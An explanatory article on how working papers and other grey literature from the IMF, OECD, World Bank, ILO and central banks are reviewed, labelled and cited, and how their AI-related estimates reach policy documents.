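# How Working Papers from International Institutions Shape AI Policy

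## What is grey literature, and what do international institutions publish about AI?

Governments making policy on artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how many jobs it will change and how much it will add to growth. Many of the estimates they use come from economists at a handful of public institutions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to its member countries and monitors their economies. The World Bank finances development. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares the policies of its mostly rich members, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for work. These institutions, along with central banks, publish much of their AI research as working papers, discussion notes and similar documents that no academic journal has refereed. Most of these documents carry a notice, usually on the first or second page,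 about whose views they represent.

Librarians call documents of this kind grey literature. Schöpfel (2011), in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, recounts that Charles Auger's handbook on technical reports did not use the term in its 1975 edition and adopted it in the second edition, in 1989. The most widely cited definition dates from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg. It covers material that government, universities, business and industry produce, in print or electronically, "which is not controlled by commercial publishers". A conference in New York added a clarification in 2004: "where publishing is not the primary activity of the producing body". The IMF meets this condition because it exists to lend money and monitor economies, even though it published about 650 pieces of research a year between 1999 and 2008, according to its Independent Evaluation Office.

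Schöpfel, an information scientist at the University of Lille, thought this wording was too loose for the internet, where almost any web page would fit it. In October 2010 Schöpfel surveyed information specialists and researchers. Of the 108 who answered, more than 60 percent still found the New York wording useful, but only about a third thought it precise. Schöpfel's revision, the Prague definition of 2010, keeps the core of the New York wording and adds conditions. The item must be a document, intellectual property law must protect it, a library or repository must have reason to want it, and it must be "of sufficient quality to be collected and preserved". The condition about quality matters most for policy, but it only requires that a document be good enough for a librarian to keep, and a librarian can sensibly keep a paper whose central estimate is wrong.

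Grey literature means documents issued outside journals and commercial books by organizations whose main business is not publishing. Definitions vary, but the differences don't matter for AI research from public institutions.

### Journal articles, preprints and other neighbours

A journal article has been through peer review. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, independent experts assess it and usually ask for changes. Editors can reject it on the experts' advice.

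Institutional papers go through internal clearance, in which the institution's managers or committees approve them before release. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the manager of the author's unit authorised a working paper for distribution, while top management approved the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's best-known report. A manager who clears a paper has to consider the institution's position as well as the quality of the research. How closely anyone checks the research varies a good deal between series.

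A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before any journal or conference has reviewed it. AI researchers post theirs on servers such as arXiv, where nobody has to approve the findings first. Working papers also come out before peer review, and economists often use them in the same way. For example, most of the articles that IMF staff placed in outside journals had first appeared as working papers or other internal publications. But an institution decides to release a working paper, gives it a series number and puts its own name on the cover. Schöpfel was unsure whether preprints count as grey literature, and proposed asking whether a library would think the item worth collecting. Schöpfel also pointed out that a document can change from grey to "white", as when a journal publishes a working paper.

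The Luxembourg definition covers both official reports and consultancy reports, so the useful distinction is who is accountable for them. A ministry or parliament issues an official report in its own name, and voters can hold it accountable for the contents. A consulting firm writes for clients or to attract them, and often keeps its data and methods private. The distinction is not always clear. For example, an AI publication from ITU (2026), the United Nations telecommunications agency, includes both the agency's disclaimer and a legal notice about Deloitte, the consulting firm.

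### How far the institution stands behind a paper

Institutions endorse some of their publications more strongly than others, and working papers least of all. A working paper is research that an institution releases under its authors' names, usually as work in progress and open to comment. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper from September, Imam and Temple (2026) asked whether AI will help poorer countries catch up. They estimated from past data that an economy in the least productive group takes about 65 years to leave it if its human capital (roughly, the schooling and skills of its people) is below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it is above. These are the two economists' estimates, so an official who writes that "the IMF estimates 65 years" is attributing to the IMF a claim it never made.

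The IMF's Staff Discussion Notes present policy-related staff analysis, so they are closer to policy and their recommendations tend to be more prominent. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, found that about one in ten job vacancies in advanced economies asks for at least one new skill, such as the IT and AI skills that employers hardly mentioned in the early 2010s. They advised countries according to whether demand for these skills exceeded supply. The Fund's chief economist authorised the note for distribution, but the IMF still printed the disclaimer on both the cover and the next page. The OECD also writes discussion papers on request. France asked for one during its 2026 presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, to inform a working group before a ministers' meeting, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation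 and economic growth*.

A policy brief is shorter still and addresses officials directly. The OECD's website labels policy briefs and working papers separately. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares definitions of AI agents, is labelled "Working paper". A nine-page document presenting evidence from the OECD's 2026 AI surveys of employers and workers, published on 1 December 2026, is labelled "Policy brief".

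A flagship report is one that an institution issues in its own name after structured review. The clearest AI example is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in August. The cover identifies it as a World Bank Group flagship, and the Bank asks people to cite "World Bank" as the author. A team inside the Bank re-ran the report's code, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (2026). That check can show that the published numbers follow from the data and code, but not that the method was good.

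The copyright page of the World Bank's report has a notice that its findings "do not necessarily reflect the views of The World Bank", its board or the governments they represent. The opening lines of the press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), did not include this caveat. In them, the Bank announced that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, and cited its own report as the source. The IMF has used a similar disclaimer. When the Independent Evaluation Office studied the *World Economic Outlook*, the *Outlook*'s disclaimer attributed its views to IMF staff and not to the IMF as a whole, although the volume included a summary of the Executive Board's discussion. A flagship report therefore commits the institution's name and reputation without fully committing its governing body.

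Governments themselves adopt only the most formal of these documents. In 2019, the OECD's member countries adopted a Recommendation on AI. It contains the AI Principles, which the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes as the first intergovernmental standard on trustworthy AI. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments have agreed to it, which is not true of any working paper. Other documents contain text that still needs a vote. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report to a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, covers the OECD's analysis of AI and work. It opens with a draft resolution, which has no formal standing until the assembly adopts it.

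### The main series and their notices

Ten series account for much of what international institutions and central banks publish on the economics of AI. They come from the bodies already introduced, the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England, the board of the US Federal Reserve, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

| Series | Notice (exact words in quotation marks, the rest in paraphrase) |
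|---|---|
| IMF Working Papers | "research in progress by the author(s)", open to comment |
| IMF Staff Discussion Notes | "policy-related analysis and research being developed by IMF staff members" |
| IMF Notes | "quickly disseminate succinct IMF analysis"; the views are the authors' |
| OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers (working papers) | "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD" |
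| ILO Working Papers | The authors alone answer for the opinions; publication is no endorsement |
| World Bank Policy Research Working Papers | Work in progress; the findings are entirely the authors' |
| BIS Working Papers | The authors' views, not necessarily those of the BIS |
| ECB Working Papers | Readers should not report the paper as the ECB's view |
| Bank of England Staff Working Papers | Research in progress; the authors' views, not Bank policy |
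| Federal Reserve Board, Finance and Economics Discussion Series | Preliminary material for discussion; no sign that the Board or colleagues agree |

Most of these notices are mild. A paper that does "not necessarily" represent the IMF's views might still represent them, and the reader has to guess whether it does. The OECD and the ECB are stricter, because they tell people what not to write. A journalist who writes "the OECD says" before a finding from one of its working papers goes against the OECD's request.

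The notice on IMF Notes has the oddest wording of the ten. It describes the contents as "IMF analysis" and in the next sentence attributes the views to the authors. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop, and its notice also disclaims the views on behalf of the participants' institutions. The IMF's working-paper notice was already in use in 2021 and appears unchanged on a February 2026 paper, *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026), which tested language models on the Fund's own country reports.

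The OECD series needs more care than the others because it includes both policy papers and working papers. The economics catalogue RePEc lists 57 numbered papers up to 2026, 34 under named authors and 23 under the OECD itself. Their status can differ widely. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is No. 55 and carries the strict notice in the table. No. 44 is the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025). Delegates in the OECD's working party on AI governance discussed an outline of it in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, a body of member governments, took it up in December 2024, then approved and declassified it in June 2025. Both papers have the same cover design and series title.

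Labels elsewhere do not help much, so anyone who wants to know how far the OECD stands behind a document has to read the small print inside it. Another catalogue page, RePEc's *OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers*, offers access statistics for "this working paper series", meaning the whole mixed list. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* web page calls No. 55 a "report", and *Benefits of AI openness*, the OECD discussion paper that France requested, is also labelled "Report". Works that the OECD does regard as reports carry a different notice, such as the one in the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint publication. There the OECD issues the work "under the responsibility of the Secretary-General", the head of the organisation, but still distances its member countries from the opinions in it.

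The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that country authorities and many other readers typically took IMF research to represent the Fund's views broadly, even though every product carried a disclaimer.

### Why so much AI economics appears in this form

International institutions publish working papers mainly for speed. Auger listed it among the advantages of reports in 1975, and an economics journal can take years to publish a submission. The IMF held its workshop on the economics of AI on 10 and 11 December 2025, and Barhoumi and colleagues published a note in April 2026. They wrote that rapid developments in the most advanced models leave a critical gap between high-level analysis and guidance that officials can use in real time. Waiting for a journal would have widened that gap. Member governments also want advice now, and staff economists can still send their research to a journal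 after releasing it as a working paper. Central banks have the same incentive. *AI paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026), examined what AI means for monetary policy while the bank still had to set interest rates. Even this route is slow for a subject that changes so quickly, as Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 on evidence that ran to October 2025.

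When much of a field's research is published as working papers, those papers cite one another. *The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI* (Comunale and Manera, 2024), an IMF working paper, reviewed the academic literature and found the evidence on employment and productivity inconclusive. Of the 15 later works that RePEc lists as citing it, eight were working papers or preprints, including a 2025 World Bank paper by Demombynes, Langbein and Weber on how exposed workers in poorer countries are to AI.

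## Who reviews an institutional paper before it is published?

It matters who reviews an institutional paper before publication because these papers often cite one another, and a mistake in one can spread to the next. At the IMF, the reviewers have usually been the author's manager and any colleagues the author asked for comments. The ECB has editors who can reject a paper. The OECD submits some papers to a committee of its member governments and lets a director release others. At several other institutions, readers cannot tell from a paper who reviewed it.

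### Inside the IMF

IMF managers approve flagship reports but only authorise working papers for distribution, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Research at the IMF* (2011) calls "a lower bar that does not imply validation of the content". A working paper's title page names whoever authorised it. For example, Abdel-Kader and de Mooij's *Tax Policy and Inclusive Growth* (2020), which came from two IMF departments, was "Authorized for distribution by Vitor Gaspar and Valerie Cerra". Gaspar headed one of the two, the Fiscal Affairs Department. The title page does not show whether anyone outside those departments read the paper.

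The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined research from 1999 to 2008 and found that the review of working papers before sign-off varied by department. In most departments, a division chief, who runs a team of economists, reviewed the papers. Some departments also had authors present their drafts at a seminar. The *World Economic Outlook* went through a formal review by several departments, but the office found no systematic process for working papers and no IMF-wide standard that would have stopped a poor one.

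Some of the IMF's checks had little to do with whether the economics was right. If staff published research outside the Fund that mentioned a particular country, the IMF sent it for comment to the Executive Director who represents that country on its board. The IMF also needed a government's agreement to publish selected issues papers, the background studies its economists write for regular consultations with a member country. The government could ask the IMF to cut or change market-sensitive passages. In the later part of the period, about 15 percent of working papers began as selected issues papers.

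Outside experts rarely read working papers before release. In 1999, an evaluation led by the economist Frederic Mishkin recommended a permanent external review of the IMF's research. Twelve years later, the Independent Evaluation Office found only isolated examples, the most prominent being a panel of academics that the Fiscal Affairs Department convened every year from 2002 to 2008. Mishkin's team also told the IMF to reduce unnecessary internal review. The IMF partly followed this advice, and its external relations department reviewed working papers less than before.

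### The OECD, the World Bank and the ILO

The OECD publishes some of its AI research under the authors' names. A senior official can authorise publication of these papers, much as at the IMF. For example, working papers from the OECD's employment directorate include the name of the director who authorised publication.

A committee reviews papers that the OECD issues as its own. At first, only member governments can see a draft. Delegates comment on it, the staff revise it, and the committee then has to agree to declassify it so the public can read it. The committee often does this by written procedure, in which the staff circulate the final text and the committee counts as having agreed if no country objects by a deadline. *AI Openness* took 19 months to go from a first outline to declassification.

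Committee comment is a real check, and IMF working papers get nothing like it. But most delegates are ministry officials, who are better placed to notice that a draft misdescribes their country's law or recommends something their government opposes than to find a mistake in a regression. A paper can therefore complete this process with wording every government can accept, even though nobody has tested its estimates.

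In the notice for its working papers, the World Bank says that one aim of the series is to get findings out quickly, "even if the presentations are less than fully polished". The Bank also notes on many recent papers that its staff have verified a package of data and code. The *World Development Report* went through the same check, which is more than most journals did until recently. It catches coding errors and numbers copied wrongly into a table, but not a badly chosen method.

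The ILO's working papers name the director who authorised publication, and the authors invite comments, but neither fact shows whether anyone refereed the work.

### Central banks

Among the central banks, the ECB describes the strictest review procedure. According to the ECB's *Research papers*, each of its research series has an editorial board to which staff submit their papers, and the ECB publishes those that meet the standard. Kuttner, Geraats and Gürkaynak (2011), in *Review of IMF Research on Monetary Policy Frameworks*, reported that the ECB also sent its working papers to external referees, and suggested that the IMF consider doing the same. As described, this is close to a journal's review process. The ECB still calls the results "work in progress" on its *Working papers* page, and expects readers to know economics. It also publishes discussion papers on policy questions, which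 it says offer "a more balanced perspective than the working papers". This is a useful warning to officials that a paper can satisfy an editorial board on technical grounds and still present only one side of a policy argument.

The Bank of England's working papers from the 2000s carried a statement that the series was externally refereed. The notice on its current staff working papers does not mention referees. The Federal Reserve Board and the BIS do not name an authorising manager or a referee on their papers either.

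Several central banks have commissioned evaluations of their research as a whole. The ECB (2011) published one by four outside experts, whose overall findings were positive. BIS managers commissioned *Independent Review of BIS Research* (Allen, Bean and De Gregorio, 2016), which compared the quality of BIS research with that of other central banks. In 2018 the Bank of England's board asked the Bank's own evaluation office for a review, which made recommendations on the role of research in the Bank's mission, researchers' careers, and the resources they need, especially data (Bank of England, 2019). Evaluations like these can push an institution to improve, but they take place after the papers are published, and the evaluators do not withdraw weak ones.

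### How good the IMF's papers were

The most detailed public evidence on the papers that pass internal clearance comes from a 2011 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. The office commissioned two panels of three academics each. One panel read 60 working papers on monetary policy frameworks, the rules and targets that central banks follow, and the other read 60 on tax and government revenue. The evaluators randomly picked between a third and a half of the working papers that the IMF had issued on each subject between 1999 and 2008.

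Two panel members read each paper separately and marked it on ten criteria, such as whether the data and methods suited the question, whether the authors had tested how much the results depended on their assumptions, and whether the conclusions followed from the analysis. They then gave the paper an overall rating on a five-point scale. Kuttner and colleagues reported the monetary panel's results, and Boadway, Heady and Kleven reported the tax panel's in *Review of IMF Research on Tax Policy* (2011).

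| Overall rating | Monetary policy papers (percent of 120 ratings, two per paper) | Tax papers (percent of 60 ratings by the first reader) |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 10 | 12 |
| Above average | 29 | 17 |
| Average | 34 | 40 |
| Below average | 23 | 28 |
| Unsatisfactory | 4 | 3 |

In its main report, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office summarized these ratings as about 10 percent of papers with the highest rating, about a third of low quality, and 5 percent unacceptable. In the panels' own tallies, the bottom two rows add up to 27 percent for the monetary papers and 32 percent for the tax papers, so "about a third" is more accurate for the tax papers.

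Most of the flaws the monetary panel described were basic. One paper reported that inflation has different effects above a certain threshold, although only four countries in its sample had ever crossed it. Others did not specify which countries they covered or where the data came from. One referred to a table that did not exist. Half of the papers scored below average on testing how robust their results were. The panel held the IMF to a stricter standard here than it would have applied to academic research, because governments may act on the results.

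Conclusions were a particular weakness. Kuttner and colleagues found a "disturbing number" of papers whose conclusions had little to do with the analysis. Some ended with stock advice, for example that governments should tackle their deficits or let the exchange rate float. One reviewer suspected an author of writing the conclusion first. In another paper, the results did not support two of the three policy conclusions in the abstract without serious qualification. The abstract is often the only part a busy official reads, so an error there is more likely to reach a policy document than a mistake in an appendix.

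Quality varied with where a paper came from. Among the monetary papers, studies of a single country or region averaged 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for other empirical work and 3.7 for theory. Most of those country studies had begun as selected issues papers, which economists often wrote in a hurry for a consultation. The IMF's regional departments were also issuing more working papers every year, because staff believed they needed them for promotion, and managers outside the Research Department tended to count publications instead of judging them. In the monetary sample, papers with a co-author from outside the IMF averaged 3.6, compared with 2.8 for papers by IMF staff alone.

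More than a third of IMF working papers appeared in professional journals within three years, about the same share as at comparable institutions. The samples are roughly in line with this. By 2011, 24 of the monetary papers had come out in journals or as book chapters, as had 15 of the tax papers, a number Boadway and colleagues called surprisingly low. Although the cover notice described the papers as research in progress, many IMF staff said they considered them finished and did not plan to revise them or send them to a journal.

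The papers in the samples are now between 18 and 27 years old, and none of them is about AI, so the one-third figure is not a reliable estimate of how many of today's AI papers are weak. The evaluation is more useful for its account of how the weak papers were published, because the main safeguard at the time, a manager's signature, is still in use.

### What the IMF changed

The IMF's managers responded to the evaluation in October 2012 with the *Implementation Plan in Response to Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation*. Every department that produced working papers was to nominate a senior staff member to make sure that it had a consistent way of verifying quality and that the managers who approved papers were accountable for them. Departments would design their own procedures and share the ones that worked. The plan also encouraged them to ask other departments for early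 comments on papers that touched on those departments' expertise.

The evaluators had asked for much more than this. They wanted clear quality standards across the IMF and suggested structured external peer review for working papers. The plan left the question of external review to a strategic review of research, which the IMF expected to hold in about 18 months. IMF staff thought the extra checking would need few new resources, though departments might have to publish fewer papers. They also pointed out that conditions in 2012 were already quite different from those the evaluators had studied, because the IMF had shrunk and the financial crisis had taken economists away from research other than the flagship reports.

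There were reasons to doubt that the plan would last. A committee on research priorities, which the IMF had set up in 1999 after Mishkin's evaluation, became inactive after 2001. Its successor, founded in 2004, was inactive by 2007. According to the plan, this was partly because of excessive bureaucracy, and the IMF replaced the committees with twice-yearly meetings between departments. Outside experts reviewing the Independent Evaluation Office concluded in early 2013 that the IMF's process for acting on the office's recommendations was "not working well", according to *IEO* (2013), a news item from the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and the World Bank. Their verdict covered all of the office's evaluations, not just the one on research.

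A scandal at the World Bank prompted the IMF's next major review of its own procedures. In 2021 the Bank ended *Doing Business*, its annual ranking of countries, after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure. The IMF published the results of its review as *Review of Institutional Safeguards* (2022). A staff working group followed the path of a staff report, the document that the IMF's economists send to the Executive Board about a country. The group identified four points where someone could strengthen or undermine the analysis: clearance by the authors' department, review by other departments, clearance by top management, and discussion with the Board and the country's authorities.

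The group judged the system strong overall, but about 18 percent of staff told a survey that someone had unduly influenced their work. The group thought staff who had faced or expected such pressure might censor themselves. The Board and management agreed to make internal review more transparent and to let the IMF's ombudsperson and mediator handle complaints of undue influence by management or the Board. These reforms concern the documents on which the IMF bases its loans and advice to countries. A working paper does not pass through those four points because the author's department can release it on its own authority.

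### Whether clearance favours the institution's views

The 2011 evaluation provides the most direct evidence on whether a manager's duty to the institution affects the research. It surveyed IMF economists on how often they had felt that their research and its conclusions had to align with the IMF's views. About 13 percent answered "very frequently" and 49 percent "somewhat frequently". In interviews, more than half of the staff said they had adjusted findings to fit what they took to be the IMF's position, or knew of cases where this had happened.

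Almost half of the government officials who answered a separate survey disagreed that IMF research allowed for alternative perspectives, as did 43 percent of IMF staff. Among staff, the figure ranged from about half in the Fiscal Affairs Department to a quarter in the Research Department, where economists had more time for their own projects.

The 62 percent figure covers all kinds of IMF research, including the flagship reports. Staff told the evaluators that they would not expect contrary views in those reports and found it easier to disagree in a working paper. The survey also measured how much pressure people felt, and an economist can feel pressure and still publish the result unchanged. But the panels of academics, who saw only the finished papers, independently found conclusions that did not follow from the analysis. Their findings support the survey, and IMF economists had little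 reason to invent a problem that reflected badly on themselves.

A few years earlier, four academic economists had judged the World Bank more harshly. Abhijit Banerjee, Angus Deaton (the chair), Nora Lustig and Kenneth Rogoff evaluated the Bank's research from 1998 to 2005. They admired a good deal of it, but thought the Bank had promoted its policies with favourable in-house findings, without a balanced account of the evidence, and had ignored its less convenient findings. Much of their criticism concerned cross-country studies of whether trade and foreign aid raise growth. They concluded that the checks meant to keep research apart from advocacy had seriously failed.

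The problem the Deaton panel complained about is hard to fix with better review of individual papers. Suppose a bank's economists write ten competent papers, six of which support its policy, and its press office and senior managers mention only those six. Every paper could pass the strictest review, and the public would still get a skewed impression of what the bank's researchers had found.

The outside panel of 2016 raised a related concern about the BIS. It thought that the bank's research compared very well with that of other central banks and had improved over the previous five years. But it also advised the BIS to become more open to challenge and to avoid "generating results to support the 'house view'", according to *BIS Research Review*, an economist's note on the panel's report. The BIS's house view stresses the long-run dangers of easy money and rising debt. In survey answers that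 the BIS published, one user of its research wrote that "unvarying support and advocacy" of the house view hurt the research's credibility. Another valued the BIS as "the last bastion of monetary discipline" and wanted it to carry on.

All of this evidence rests on what people told evaluators or on expert judgement. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková, Elisabeth Kempf and Ľuboš Pástor, two of whom worked at central banks, tried to measure the effect from studies' numerical results. They collected 54 studies that estimated how much quantitative easing had raised output and prices in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Quantitative easing is the policy of buying large amounts of bonds to push down long-term interest rates when a central bank cannot cut its main rate much further. Central bank researchers wrote some of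 the studies and academics wrote others, so Fabo and co-authors could compare the two groups' estimates.

"Fifty Shades of QE" compares research on quantitative easing by central bank researchers and academics. The central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation and used more positive language in their abstracts. All of them reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output went on to have better careers. A survey of central banks also found that managers were substantially involved in producing research.

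Martin Weale, who had voted on bond purchases as a member of the Bank of England's monetary policy committee, and Tomasz Wieladek challenged the result in 2022. They re-ran the comparison with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates, and some of the differences were no longer statistically significant. With only 54 studies, a few very large estimates can strongly affect the average. Fabo and co-authors replied that there was no good reason to give those estimates less weight. Most of them came from influential central bank papers, and the five papers with the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in respected journals. They added that leading central banks had relied on these papers when explaining their policies to the public.

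A gap between the two groups does not prove that central bankers bend their results. They may know more about how the purchases worked, or have better data. Economists who think bond purchases work may also be more willing to join a central bank, and academics have an incentive to publish findings that contradict official opinion. The link with careers is harder to explain in these ways, though it cannot show what any particular researcher intended. On balance, the study makes it reasonable to expect some bias when an institution's staff evaluate its policy, but the size of that bias is disputed.

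Most AI research by these institutions is a different case. The IMF does not build AI systems, and nobody there would be embarrassed if AI turned out to threaten 30 percent of jobs instead of 40. Any bias towards the institution's views is probably weaker in such estimates than in the recommendations that follow them, where authors can easily repeat advice the institution was already giving, such as spending more on training. Such bias may be stronger at the World Bank, which finances digital projects and has promoted AI as a lifeline for poorer countries.

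Stricter review could push working papers further into line with the IMF's policies. The evaluators interviewed four current and former directors of the IMF's Research Department. Most acknowledged that working papers got little screening and agreed that it was time to look at the process again, but they worried that attempts to set quality standards might lead to censorship. If the person who judges a paper's quality also has to defend the IMF's policies, that person can reject an unwelcome paper for a weak method and accept a welcome one with the same weakness. One director suggested an early seminar for every paper, where colleagues could criticise it but not block it. Another did not read working papers and had no interest in vetting them.

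To get around this, the evaluators proposed that a paper first go through a thorough quality review, after which staff would be free to publish it even if the results did not match the IMF's policy messages. They also argued that once working papers expressed more varied views, the public would be less likely to mistake any one for the IMF's opinion. External referees would help, because an academic in another country has no stake in the IMF's advice. This is the strongest argument for the ECB's approach, though it depends on the editors choosing referees who are likely to disagree.

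### What journal peer review adds

A journal's main advantage is that its referees and editors do not work for the author's employer. An author can submit a rejected paper to another journal, but each submission exposes the work to more readers who are looking for faults.

Journals also select for things that governments don't need. Kuttner and colleagues noted that editors want novelty, so a careful application of a standard method to one country may be very useful to its finance ministry but have no chance in a good journal. Nearly two-thirds of IMF working papers did not appear in a journal within three years, but that doesn't mean they were all flawed. Several of the papers that the monetary panel rated highly had hardly any citations.

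Referees also disagree with one another. The three members of the tax panel were experts in the same field and used the same form, but as first readers, two of them gave average ratings of 2.7 and 2.9, while the third gave 3.6. They largely agreed about the best papers, but their lists of the worst overlapped very little. In one case, a reader rated a paper above average, partly for its novel choice of political variables. The other reader rated it below average because it did not address the possibility that the outcome it was trying to explain had affected those same variables. At a journal with a single referee, the decision would have depended on which of the two the editor asked.

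Journal referees do not usually re-run a paper's calculations. Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to reproduce the main results of 67 papers from 13 well-regarded economics journals. They published their findings in 2015 in the Federal Reserve Board's discussion series, without a journal's approval. Using only the authors' files, they reproduced the results of 22 papers. With the authors' help, and excluding papers whose data or software they could not get, they reproduced 29 of 59. Some leading journals have since begun to check code before publication, as the World Bank does.

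Peer review does not seem to stop researchers from hunting for significant results, either. In a 2023 article in the *American Economic Review*, Abel Brodeur, Scott Carrell, David Figlio and Lester Lusher studied submissions to an economics journal and found that suspiciously many results in the initial submissions only just passed the usual threshold of statistical significance. Editors tended to reject some of these papers at once, but referees favoured significant results, so the whole process made little difference to the overall pattern. Refereeing also did not close the gap between central bankers and academics, since the largest central bank estimates had appeared in good journals.

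Even when peer review improves a paper, it often comes too late to inform policy. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in a 2013 working paper that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. By the time a journal published the paper in 2017, officials had been quoting the number for years.

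## How do these papers reach AI policy documents?

Officials quoted Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate for years before a journal published it. Papers from the IMF, the OECD and similar institutions can also reach officials without a journal. The institution publicises them, other institutions cite them, governments ask for them, and campaigners and journalists pass them on. Some of these routes leave footnotes that researchers can count, but a private briefing for a minister usually leaves none.

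### Blogs and speeches

The institution that releases a paper is usually the first to publicise it. In January 2024 Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, wrote a post on the IMF's blog presenting a new Staff Discussion Note on AI and jobs, the source of the Fund's 40 percent figure. Readers could learn the main finding from the head of the IMF without opening the note, although its disclaimer attributed the views to its authors.

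Speeches can do the same for another institution's research. On 23 March 2026 Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, spoke about AI and the euro area economy. The notes to his charts cited an OECD index that scores how well countries have put the Recommendation on AI into practice. They also described groups based on "AI intensity" as following "the OECD methodology", and referred readers to *A sectoral taxonomy of AI intensity*, No. 30 in the OECD's AI series. That paper names Calvino, Dernis, Samek and Ughi as its authors, but the chart notes credited the method to the OECD.

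Lane's speech is one of 15 entries on a web page where the OECD lists official documents that cite its AI work. Several of the examples below come from the same page.

### Citation by other institutions

A government that relies on one institution's report may also be relying on another's research, perhaps without knowing it. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* drew on the OECD's AI website for a chart of trends in AI publications and patents, and used OECD data on how many firms had adopted AI. An April 2025 IMF working paper on AI and productivity in Europe combined the method of the IMF's jobs note with OECD data to work out which industries are most exposed to AI.

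Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, studied this kind of indirect influence in nearly 10,000 policy documents about AI, which had over 1.6 million links to research articles. They distinguished it from direct influence and found that it mattered a good deal, with intergovernmental organisations acting as "key intermediaries". Research from EU countries mainly supported policymaking in the EU itself and in these organisations, while American research supported policymaking both in the United States and abroad. Because the links are to research articles, the study is better evidence of how institutions pass on academics' work than of how widely their own papers spread.

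International institutions mostly cite a fairly small group of academics. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, linked 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023 to the papers' authors. They found that a small number of scientists, many of whom write papers together, dominated the citations. The data cover every subject, and AI may differ. If it is similar, the same conclusion in reports from the World Bank, the OECD and the IMF may not have come from three separate teams.

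### Requests from governments, strategies and parliamentary reports

Governments sometimes order the research themselves. France requested the discussion paper on AI openness for its G7 presidency, South Korea's government commissioned the OECD's 2025 report on AI and the Korean labour market, and the European Commission paid for an OECD report on how EU countries were carrying out their joint plan on AI. Officials are unlikely to overlook a paper they asked for. They have also had a say in what question it answers, which matters when a government later cites the paper in support of its policy.

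Governments often need a number to show what AI is worth in their national strategies. The UK government used an IMF estimate of productivity gains when it launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The European Commission's October 2025 strategy for AI in science used OECD evidence secondhand. Its footnote credits the OECD's AI Policy Observatory as reported in a 2025 paper by Bianchini and others, so anyone checking the claim would have to find that paper before looking for the OECD data behind it.

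Parliaments have research staff who read these papers for members. In a 2025 report on regulating AI, the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, cited the OECD's explanatory memorandum on the definition of an AI system. The OECD issued the memorandum under its own name as No. 8 in its AI series. Karamanli's report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly was entirely about the OECD's AI research.

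### Public consultations

In the United States, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Companies, universities and campaign groups use their comments to put research in front of the agency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what these commenters cite in comments about AI.

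They collected comments from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets came from ten agencies and were included only if they had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Of the 13,698 comments, 2,664 remained after the team removed attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical comments from mass campaigns. A language model then extracted the citations, and the team compared its output with documents they had labelled by hand.

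Of the citations to research articles, 41.9 percent were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. The team counted 921 different preprints, of which 401, or 43.5 percent, later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Many of the others were recent and may still do so. The share of preprints ranged from 26 percent for trade associations to 51 percent for civil society groups, but these differences were not statistically significant once the team allowed for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisation.

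In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as individual firms. Given the common worry that industry buries regulators in technical material, one might expect firms to cite more. Preprints made up 64 percent of firms' citations to research by their own staff, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The figure for firms is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further research.

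None of these percentages measures the use of IMF or OECD papers. More than half of the citations in the comments were classed as websites, a category that includes anything the team could not match to a research catalogue, a legal source or a US government address. An OECD report could therefore be in the same category as a company's blog. The team also did not look at why each source was cited, so a commenter who criticized a paper counts the same as one who relied on it.

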